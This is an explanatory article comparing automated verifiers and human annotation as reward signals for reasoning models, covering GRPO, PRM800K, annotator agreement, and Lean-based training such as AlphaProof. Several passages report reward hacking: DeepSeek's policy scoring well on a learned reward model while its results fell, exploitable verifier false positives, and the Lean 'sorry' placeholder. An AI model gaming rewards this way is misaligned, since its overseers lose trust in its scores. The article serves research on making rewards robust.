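# Automated checking versus human annotation as the training signal for reasoning models

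## What is a training signal, and where can it come from?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in many written steps before giving an answer. Developers usually build one in stages. A network first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and it may then learn to imitate worked examples. After that, it attempts problems, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This last stage is called reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the policy (a rule for producing outputs), and the score each output receives is called the reward.

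A training signal is the information that determines which of a model's outputs training makes more or less likely. In reinforcement learning, this signal is the reward. For a mathematics problem, the reward can come from a person who reads and marks the attempt, or from a program that compares the last line with an answer key. Since 2024, developers of reasoning models have increasingly relied on programs. The usual argument is that automated signals cost less than human labels and are more trustworthy, especially when the program is a proof checker. This argument combines several claims that need separate evidence. Understanding how a reward affects the model helps distinguish them.

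### How a model learns from a reward

Take one problem. The policy writes several attempts at it, which differ because a language model picks each next word partly at random. Each attempt gets a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then has to turn these rewards into a change in the model. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

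A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A_i is the attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in the attempt if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Two other terms in the full formula keep the policy from moving too far in one step or too far from a reference copy of itself.

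Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes attempts like the two correct ones more likely and attempts like the six wrong ones less likely. The calculation ignores how an attempt reached its answer, so every token in a correct attempt gets +1.73, even where the reasoning is muddled.

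| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean | Std | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none |

When all eight rewards are equal, as in the last row, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the group. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and makes G attempts, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that it solves one time in twenty, eight attempts give no signal about 66% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using a small Llama model's recorded success rate on each. At eight attempts each, 44% of the problems would yield no update.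 For 11%, the model had succeeded in all or none of its 64 recorded tries, so on those rates larger groups would not help either. One remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to sample extra problems and discard those with uniform rewards. A verifier is therefore useful on problems that the model sometimes solves, where it has to tell the good attempts from the bad ones.

The loop also needs a great many verdicts. The DeepSeek team trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, for 10,400 steps, drawing 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). No team of annotators could read all of those roughly 5.3 million attempts while the model trained, and this limits how human judgement can enter the loop.

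### Labels from people

Human annotation takes a few standard forms. An annotator may compare two outputs and pick the better one, which gives a preference, or grade a single output, with a mark out of ten or a plain "correct". For reasoning, an annotator may also mark each step of a solution as sound or not, which gives step labels. A verdict on the final result alone is an outcome label.

People can label only a small share of what a policy writes, so developers use the labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what an annotator would have decided. The reward model then scores the millions of attempts that nobody reads. When the labels are preferences, the whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A label can misrepresent the annotator's judgement, or the reward model can predict the label wrongly, and either error can occur without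 the other.

A process reward model scores the individual steps of an attempt. *DeepSeekMath* describes how GRPO can use one. The advantage of a token is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards, so a bad step lowers the credit of that step and the steps before it. With outcome labels, every token in the attempt shares one number. Step labels therefore carry more information per attempt, but they are hard to get. When the DeepSeek team tried process rewards again for R1, they had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether an intermediate step was right, and they found that manual labelling of steps did not scale.

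### Verdicts from programs

An automated verifier is a program that scores an output without a person. Three kinds do most of the work.

- An answer matcher finds the final answer in an attempt and compares it with a reference answer.
- A test suite runs the code that the model wrote and checks the results. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a function for Fibonacci numbers, which must return 55 for the tenth.
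- A proof checker reads a proof in a formal language, most often that of the proof assistant Lean, and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of a logic.

Automated checkers cover very different amounts of the output. An answer matcher checks only the last line. A test suite checks how a program behaves on the inputs someone chose. A proof checker verifies every step, but only in proofs written in its own formal language, which mathematicians and language models don't ordinarily use to explain things.

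Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, also counts language models that judge an attempt against a reference as a family of verifiers. Such an LLM judge needs no annotator at training time, but its verdict is a learned prediction, like a reward model's, so it falls somewhere between fixed rules and human judgement.

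All of these automated verifiers still depend on human work. Somebody wrote the reference answer, the tests, or the formal statement of the theorem. For one set of programming problems, the DeepSeek team had a language model propose test cases, then filtered them using existing submissions to the problems. They dropped tests that known correct programs failed and kept those that caught known incorrect ones. People do their part before the model's attempts are checked, and one answer key can be used for any number of attempts.

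### One problem by both routes

The DeepSeek team print a competition problem from their training data that shows the difference. Positive numbers a_1, …, a_n add up to 17, and S_n is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + a_k²) for k from 1 to n. S_n is a whole number for exactly one n, and the task is to find that n. The model's solution shows that S_n = √(n⁴ + 289). For S_n to be a whole number m, n⁴ + 289 must equal m², so (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. The only factors that work are 1 and 289, which give n = 12 and S_n = 145.

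In automated checking, a program finds the 12 in the box where the model must put its final answer, compares it with the answer key, and returns a reward of 1. It ignores everything above the box. If the model had made a mistake in the last subtraction and written 13, the reward would have been 0, however good the rest of the derivation was.

A human annotator would probably start by reading the solution. If asked to choose between two attempts that both end in 12, the annotator might prefer the one that is easier to follow. If asked to label steps, a careful annotator would stop where the model sets some derivatives to zero and assumes, without proof, that the resulting value is the minimum. The answer is correct because every term in the sum is convex, but a strict marker of written proofs would still deduct marks for the missing justification. The label then goes into the training set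 of a reward model, and the policy receives the reward model's estimates for other attempts, which may or may not reflect that marker's strictness.

A proof checker would need more than the number 12. It would need a formal statement that S_n is a whole number exactly when n is 12, and a formal proof of it, which could not leave the gap about the minimum. Proof checkers are attractive because they mechanically check reasoning as closely as the strictest marker would. But they also require a person or a program to write a formal statement that means the same as the problem.

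### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A false positive is a bad output that gets a reward, and a false negative is a good output that doesn't. In Gupta and Joshi's simplest example of a false negative, an answer matcher compares character strings and rejects "1/2" because its key has "0.5".

What counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted. Suppose an attempt at the problem above goes wrong in its reasoning but reaches 12 by a lucky guess. The reward of 1 is correct if the aim was right final answers, but it is a false positive if the aim was valid reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi point out for all rewards based only on final answers. Much of the disagreement over how reliable automated signals are comes from people having different aims in mind. Human labels can also be false positives or false negatives, since an annotator can pass a flawed proof or fail a sound but unfamiliar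 one.

Under the GRPO formula, a group of eight wrong attempts produces no update if every verdict is correct. If one verdict is a false positive, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the training step pushes the model towards a bad output. A chance error may never recur. But if the error depends on some feature of the output that the model can learn to produce, such as a certain opening phrase, it is exploitable, and training will tend to make it more frequent.

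### From RLHF to RLVR

RLHF came first. DeepSeek traces it to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it a standard part of building chat models in 2022. It suited tasks, such as conversation, that have no answer key. Lambert lists several attempts from 2022 and 2023 to reward language models for correct answers, but these did not reach the scale of the later reasoning models.

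The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024), which describes an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team kept the training objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verification function. An attempt earned a reward of 10 if it passed the check and 0 otherwise. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. The team first planned to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards, but changed the name because a checking function can also handle tasks with many correct outputs. The verifiable reward worked better alone than with a reward model's scores added. The gains from this training were modest. On a school mathematics benchmark, the smaller model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the larger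 one stayed at 93.5%.

*DeepSeek-R1* made the method popular in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI's o1 had shown what reasoning models could do. The DeepSeek team trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, without human-written solutions to imitate, and used only rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

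The team also avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because, they wrote, such models are open to reward hacking in long training runs, which means that the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the whole process. They had seen reward hacking themselves when they trained against a reward model for helpfulness, and the reward kept rising while the policy's results on competitive programming fell. For the final R1 model they therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement-learning stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, similarly explains that rule-based rewards come first to build up reasoning skills that are still fragile, and that preference rewards become feasible once those skills are solid.

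This experience is weaker evidence against human annotation than it is often taken to be. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the preference pairs used to train DeepSeek's helpfulness model, in place of human annotators. The learned predictor then failed under heavy optimization. That is a real problem for RLHF, which depends on such predictors, but it is little evidence of how often a person who reads a solution misjudges it.

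### Three claims and a reply

The DeepSeek team concluded that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. That conclusion rests on three claims.

1. Automated signals are cheaper. A rule can score millions of attempts, while a person has to read each one. This depends on what it costs to produce the answer keys, tests and formal statements in the first place.
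2. They are more dependable. A fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same output every time, and Gupta and Joshi note a wide assumption that such rewards are hard to game. But a rule can also be wrong in the same way every time.
3. Some of them are exact. An earlier survey, which Gupta and Joshi cite, presents RLVR as all but ending reward hacking on the ground that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

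One of these claims can be true when another is false. An answer matcher could be very cheap to run but often wrong, and a proof checker could be exact but need good formal statements that are expensive to produce.

The opposing view rests on people's ability to judge answers that programs cannot. In Lambert's examples, a program can check a sum of prime numbers by comparing it with the correct answer, 77, but there is no definitive answer to compare with an explanation of opportunity cost, which has to be clear, complete and helpful. Some mathematics is also hard to check, and the DeepSeek team left proofs out of R1's reinforcement-learning data for this reason. A training set chosen for what a program can check will tend to produce a model that is good at those things in particular. People who hold this view can accept that programs compare numbers better than tired annotators do. The DeepSeek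 team also used human annotators where rules were not enough, including to rewrite some of R1-Zero's hard-to-read reasoning in a more natural style. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, the team used human annotation to create examples for the model to imitate and ran reinforcement learning for only some hundreds of steps. According to Lambert, reasoning models trained with a large amount of RLVR still go through large amounts of RLHF.

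## How are human labels made, and how often are they wrong?

Evidence about human annotators has to come from datasets in which people read the reasoning themselves. The best known is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which contains about 800,000 labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI collected them.

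### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

The team wanted to train a process reward model, which needs a verdict on every step. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers, so a program could check the final answers. No simple program could judge the steps, and for those the team turned to people. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line. The labellers, whom the paper thanks along with the data company Scale, gave each step one of three ratings:

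- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computation in it is easy to verify.
- **Positive:** the step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- **Negative:** any other step.

A step can be rated negative without being false, for instance if it makes no sense at that point in the solution. The neutral rating was loosely defined. The labelling instructions use it for sound steps that lead nowhere, while the main text of the paper also uses it for subtly misleading steps. Lightman and colleagues put off deciding how to count neutral steps and eventually treated them as positive, which changed their main result by less than a percentage point.

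Labellers could see the correct final answer, because seeing it sometimes helps people notice their own misunderstandings. They did not see a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

In the first phase, labellers rated several alternative versions of each step and could write their own if all the alternatives were bad. This was slow and repetitive and produced only about 5% of the data. In the second phase, labellers read whole solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Obvious mistakes teach a reward model little, so in each of ten rounds the team ranked new solutions with its current best reward model and sent labellers the highest-rated ones that had a wrong final answer. Each of these contained a mistake that the reward model had missed, unless the program had misgraded the answer. The team then retrained the reward model on the new labels. Only 13.2%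 of the solutions from this phase reached the correct answer, so labellers usually knew there was an error, and the difficulty was finding it in a solution that looked convincing.

For quality control, the researchers marked some solutions themselves and noted which steps a labeller could reasonably call incorrect. To join the second phase, a labeller had to mark 30 of these solutions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into every round and dropped labellers whose quality slipped too far. They also wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

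The labellers produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing the quality-control items and the labels from tasks that a labeller could not complete, the team had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 labels per solution.

### One solution, marked step by step

Lightman and colleagues show a solution to this problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to hers. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? The paper marks only the error, which is at step 9. The other ratings in the table apply the labelling definitions.

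| Step | Content | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Probability is favourable outcomes divided by possible outcomes, so count both, starting with the total | Neutral |
| 5 | Alice can choose any of 5 balls, then Bob any of 6 | Positive |
| 6 | The process can happen in 5 × 6 = 30 ways | Positive |
| 7 | Now count the favourable outcomes | Neutral |
| 8 | The two must have exchanged balls of the same colour | Positive |
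| 9 | There are five colours, so there are five ways to do this | Negative |
| 10–11 | There are 5 favourable outcomes, so the probability is 5/30 = 1/6 | No label |

Step 9 is wrong because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice sent, and he can return either. There are 10 favourable outcomes, so the answer is 1/3. The mistake is easy to overlook, and OpenAI's trained reward model missed it.

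Steps 10 and 11 have no label because labeling in PRM800K's second phase stopped at the first negative step. Other projects handle such steps differently. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), which describes an earlier project on school problems, counts every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts a step as incorrect if it derives from an earlier mistake, so step 11 would be labeled incorrect even though 5/30 does equal 1/6. Careful annotators can therefore give the same step different labels because their instructions differ.

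### Where the 20% figure comes from

*DeepSeekMath* states that "approximately 20%" of the annotations in PRM800K are incorrect, even though well-trained annotators labelled it carefully. The only support is a footnote citing one comment in a discussion thread on the dataset's GitHub page. The DeepSeek team report no audit of their own and mention the figure in passing while arguing that training algorithms should tolerate unreliable rewards.

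It is also unclear whether the 20% refers to labels or solutions. The wording suggests individual labels. But if one step label in five were wrong, and errors were independent, only about 9% of solutions (0.8 to the power 10.7) would have every label right. PRM800K rates about 73% of its steps as correct, so even someone who approved every step without reading would disagree with it only 27% of the time. If instead one solution in five contains a wrong label, the error rate per step is only about 2%. This reading fits the entrance test better, since a labeller could pass while getting 7 of the 30 solutions wrong. Either way, the 20% is a rough estimate from an informal source, not a measured error rate.

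### How often annotators agree

Measuring annotators' error rate directly requires verdicts known to be correct, and projects usually hire annotators because they don't have those. Most projects therefore report how often annotators agree with each other.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the earliest error in each solution, or to declare every step correct. Three people read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more readers, one at a time, until three gave the same answer, and discarded the solution if three never agreed. The paper confirms the often-quoted discard rate of about 30%. This rate measures failed agreement and probably overstates how often annotators misjudged whether a solution was sound, because two people who both rejected a solution but blamed different steps counted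 as disagreeing.

Even among the solutions that survived, the first three readers often differed, especially on harder problems and on flawed solutions:

| Source of problems | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

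The first three readers agreed on about 66% of the solutions that were kept, weighting each group by its number of solutions. That is roughly 46% of all the solutions they read, including the discarded ones.

Discard rates depend heavily on how many annotators must agree. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a set of scientific and logical reasoning problems, asked three annotators with bachelor's degrees to identify the first wrong step and the type of error. It discarded about 15% of solutions, half of ProcessBench's rate, but required only a majority of the three to agree. The 2022 school-problem project lost about 20% of its data to low agreement between annotators and ambiguous problems combined.

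Experts usually label whole proofs by giving them marks. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), five experts with olympiad or similar experience graded 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Some of that agreement comes from the proofs being weak. The average mark on the US team selection tests was 1.26, and graders who give mostly zeros and ones will often be within a point of each other.

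A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proof problems, reports a kappa of 0.40 for 144 pairs of grades on a scale from 0 to 3. The graders gave the same grade in 56.2% of pairs and were within one point in 89.6%. If this is the standard form of kappa, chance would have produced about 27% exact agreement, and the observed rate was 40% of the way from there to perfect agreement. The paper calls this moderately reliable and predicts that its regular graders, who are specialists in their own questions, will do better.

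Experts disagree most about proofs of middling quality. *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports blind grading of 56 proofs that six AI systems wrote for ten research problems. At least three mathematicians read the proofs for each problem, and a proof counted as correct or incorrect only if they all agreed. They accepted 16, rejected 33 and split on the other 7. Four of those seven came from one system, and the experts accepted half of its other proofs and rejected half. They unanimously rejected all 20 proofs from the two weakest systems. A model in training produces many attempts that look plausible but may be flawed, so agreement on clearly bad proofs is a poor guide to how well people would label its output.

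### Why annotators get it wrong

Some labeling errors occur because the mathematics is difficult. Zheng and colleagues asked their annotators only to find mistakes, not to solve the problems. Even so, the annotators reported hesitating when they weren't sure of the right approach, and their work became slower and worse. To make the task easier, the team supplied reference solutions but still told annotators to check every step. A reference solution helps with standard arguments, but an unfamiliar route to the answer won't match it, so the annotator must judge that route without help.

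Differing standards for a missing justification are another cause. Hard2Verify uses a strict standard, under which a step fails if it relies on a result that the solution hasn't properly stated, justified or applied. Pandit and colleagues, at Salesforce, collected 200 solutions by three leading models of 2025 to recent olympiad-level problems. The data company Turing supplied the annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees in mathematics. They had the official solutions and refined the instructions with the researchers in a pilot study. After the first annotation, each solution went through three rounds of human review, and the whole effort took over 500 hours. Of the 1,860 labelled steps, 780 are incorrect.

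Their examples show how much this standard matters. In one solution, a model proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The annotators caught this, and any competent marker would fail the step. In another, a model used Weyl's theorem, a standard result about how multiples of an irrational number spread out. The annotators objected that it had left out one of the cases, which is a real gap. They also wanted the solution to specify the estimate it used and the choice of n, but a more lenient marker might think a reader could fill in those details. Disagreement between a strict marker and a lenient one would appear in the data as noise, even if each applied a consistent rule.

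Evidence for fatigue is more indirect. OpenAI's labellers spent much of the first phase supervising long, uninteresting solutions, and the team later had to keep testing labellers and removing those whose work got worse. Tiredness could explain part of this decline, but so could carelessness or confusion about the instructions. Even well-qualified people miss details. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares expert grades with those of an LLM judge on 840 proofs. The two differed mostly over whether a proof was incorrect or partly correct. The paper suggests that the judge may detect nuances that human graders overlook, but still recommends using it alongside human checking.

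### Why agreement is not correctness

If three annotators each judge a proof correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and all three are wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. But if one proof in five contains a step that fools everybody, and the annotators judge the rest correctly, they will always agree and still be wrong 20% of the time, and adding more annotators would not help.

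Real annotators fall somewhere in between. In ProcessBench, three annotators sometimes agreed that every step was correct although the final answer was wrong. Unless the reference answer was wrong, they had all missed the same error. Zheng and colleagues removed these cases, which made up less than 1% of the data and came mostly from olympiad-level problems. They could find these cases only because the problems had reference answers. If all three annotators had missed an error in a proof with no final answer, the mislabeled proof would have stayed in the dataset.

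Agreement rates can still give a rough idea of accuracy. If two equally good graders give yes-or-no verdicts and err independently, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², where a is each grader's accuracy. The IMProofBench graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, which implies an accuracy of about 97%. They agreed 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained incorrect logic, which implies about 79%. If graders tend to make the same mistakes, their true accuracy is lower than these estimates. If some cases have no definite right answer, the calculation doesn't apply to them.

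Projects often settle disagreements by discussion. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts graded 48 solutions separately, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one grade for each solution. Discussion can correct an oversight when one grader points to a line the other missed, but it can also let the more confident grader win. The dataset then contains a single grade, with no record that the case was difficult. Discarding disputed solutions, as ProcessBench did, makes the remaining labels more reliable but leaves out many of the hard cases that a reward model would need to learn.

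### What human graders do well

Human readers find faults that answer matching cannot. In ProcessBench, annotators found a wrong step in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions that reached the correct final answer, compared with 3.5% of such solutions to grade-school problems.

They can also give partial credit. One marking scheme from Ma and colleagues, for a 2025 US olympiad problem about polynomials, gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for an argument that two polynomials share a zero coefficient, 2 for deducing that a third has two zeros in a row, and 2 for proving that this forces a nonreal root. Partial marks can provide a training signal even when no proof is complete. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and seven get 1 point while the eighth gets 3. If only complete proofs earned a reward, all eight would get 0 and the model would learn nothing under GRPO. With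 the partial marks, the best attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. In training, though, a reward model would assign the marks, and the policy might learn to get higher marks without improving its proofs.

A language model drafted these marking schemes, and the experts used their own judgement to correct for problems they found in the drafts. Many drafts gave credit for merely stating a lemma. They also usually followed the official solution, so a student who proved a weaker but useful result by another route could get no marks. Ma and colleagues told their graders to use the scheme as a detailed reference and to credit valid alternatives.

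People can also ignore faults that don't matter, such as unusual notation that an answer matcher may mishandle. In the second round of grading that Zhao and colleagues report, mathematicians passed a proof if it was flawless or needed only minor revisions, whereas a proof checker has no category for minor revisions.

Human judgement is most valuable where nobody has written a formal statement, as with most research mathematics, or where the question is whether an argument shows insight. Experts also agree less on these judgements. The IMProofBench graders agreed 68.9% of the time about mathematical insight, against 93.7% for the end result. The differences were smaller in *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark built from research papers in theoretical computer science. Its experts agreed 93% of the time when checking formal proofs, 90% when checking theorem statements in ordinary language, and 86%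 when identifying a paper's core claims.

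## How does a proof checker become a reward?

Human graders disagree about how much justification a proof needs, whereas a proof checker applies fixed rules. Most current work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A proof assistant helps people write formal proofs and then checks them. Lean's users maintain a shared library called Mathlib, which contains more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs, according to *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026).

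### A small proof in Lean

Here is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, with a proof:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  use m + n
  omega
```

The first line is the formal statement. It introduces two natural numbers, a and b, and two hypotheses, `ha` (a is even) and `hb` (b is even). The claim to prove comes after the last colon. In Mathlib, a number is even if it equals r + r for some r.

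The four lines below the statement are tactics. A tactic is a small program that changes the proof state, which consists of the available hypotheses and the goals not yet proved.

| Tactic | What it does | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha` | Names a number m with a = m + m | a + b is even |
| `obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb` | Names a number n with b = n + n | a + b is even |
| `use m + n` | Proposes m + n as half of the sum | a + b = (m + n) + (m + n) |
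| `omega` | Solves the remaining arithmetic | None |

No goals remain, so the proof is complete. The single line `exact ha.add hb` would also work, because Mathlib already contains this theorem.

Now suppose a student writes both numbers as twice the same m. In Lean, the equivalent mistake is to write `use m + m` in the third line. Lean accepts that line because a proof may propose any natural number here. The goal becomes a + b = (m + m) + (m + m), which is false if a is 0 and b is 2. The `omega` tactic then fails, and Lean rejects the proof with an error on the fourth line. The mistake is in the third line, and this mismatch will matter later for methods that use Lean's error messages.

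Tactics can be complicated and may contain bugs, so Lean doesn't rely on them to be correct. Each tactic helps build a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. For the theorem above, the term pairs the number m + n with evidence that a + b is twice that number. A small program called the kernel then checks the term. It has about 8,000 lines of C++, according to *The State of Lean* by Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026). The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, notes that the kernel can't check whether that statement is the one its author intended.

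### From verdict to training loop

Turning the verdict into a reward takes one line. For a statement x and an attempted proof y,

R(x, y) = 1 if y proves x, and 0 otherwise.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) uses this reward. The reward needs no reference proof, and Lean checks a proof the same way whether its approach is familiar or not, even if nobody has proved the theorem before.

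The reward function needs a few more conditions. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof. A file that contains it still compiles, with a warning, so the training system has to look for it and give no reward. Some proofs also take too long to check. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, allow 15 seconds per attempt and treat anything slower as a failure. A reward of 0 can therefore mean that a proof is wrong, unfinished or too slow to check.

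The full training loop goes roughly like this:

1. Developers collect formal statements. People write some of them, and a language model translates others from ordinary mathematics, which is called autoformalization.
2. The policy attempts each statement several times, writing either a whole proof at once or one tactic at a time.
3. Lean checks the attempts.
4. An algorithm updates the policy. It may be GRPO, or it may simply train the model to imitate its own successful proofs, a method known as expert iteration.
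5. The system moves on to harder statements as the policy improves, and spends less time on those it can already prove reliably.

### AlphaProof

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its training in detail. AlphaProof is built around a network with 3 billion parameters, which started by imitating people. It learned first from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 Mathlib examples of the tactic a human author used in a given proof state.

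AlphaProof then needed far more formal statements than people had written in Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and, for about 50 of them, explained the translation step by step. The team fine-tuned a Gemini model on this material and had it translate other problems that experts had also translated. A light version of AlphaProof tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the expert's, and the team added those it proved equivalent to the translator's training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. The translator eventually turned about 1 million problems into 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem.

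Many of these translations were wrong. On 50 olympiad problems, a panel of about three Lean experts judged 60% of the translator's first attempts correct. Hubert and colleagues argue that a wrong translation is still useful for training, because it is a definite mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The system chose at random which to attempt. Wrong translations work for learning to prove things in general, but they don't help anyone who wants a proof of the original problem.

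AlphaProof writes proofs one tactic at a time. The network proposes several tactics and estimates how many steps remain. Lean runs each tactic, the system discards those that fail, and a tree search explores the most promising resulting states. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search has to prove all of them.

The reward also differs slightly from the simple formula. Each tactic subtracts 1 point, and when a proof branches, only the longest branch counts. The four-tactic proof above would score −4 and the one-line version −1, so the reward favors shorter proofs. Of its own attempts, AlphaProof still trains only on the completed proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts. These supply 90% of the training examples, and the other 10% come from Mathlib.

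A program called the matchmaker chooses which statements AlphaProof attempts next. It favours new statements and those that AlphaProof has solved in some recent attempts but not others. It gives low priority to statements that AlphaProof always proves or never solves, and it doesn't return to a statement once AlphaProof has disproved it. As with GRPO, statements with mixed results are the most useful.

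The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), or 20 days on 4,000 chips. Producing the formal statements took about 100,000 TPU-days.

For very hard problems, AlphaProof can continue training on the problem itself. A Gemini model generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and a copy of AlphaProof trains on them along with the original. The table shows how results improved with more computing power per problem. The first benchmark, miniF2F, contains mostly high-school competition problems. The second consists of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry, and the third comes from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition.

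| Average computing per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof's improvement during the main run is stronger evidence for the training signal. The team tested it at several stages, starting with the version that had only imitated Mathlib, and its success rate on unseen problems rose steadily. The final version solved about 30% of the past IMO problems with only 300 search steps, which earlier versions couldn't do even with far more search.

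At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof attempted the five non-geometry problems, which experts had translated into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a Gemini model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. It then proved three of the five problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants had solved, but it did not solve the two combinatorics problems. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Together with a separate geometry system, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold.

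AlphaProof relied on people to write the library, the first translations and the examples of how to vary a problem, but not to grade its millions of attempts.

### Lean provers in 2026

Newer provers have surpassed these results. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*, an open model from July 2026, solves every miniF2F problem and 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, the collection that AlphaProof's Putnam problems came from. It also solves 87% of a set of graduate-level algebra problems and 34% of a doctoral-level set. Mistral AI trained it by reinforcement learning in two settings. In one, the model submits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of budget. In the other, it edits files and runs commands as a programmer would, and a separate verifier checks the finished theorems. The number of PutnamBench problems it solved rose from 44 with 50,000 tokens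 per attempt to 493 with 1 million and 587 with 4 million.

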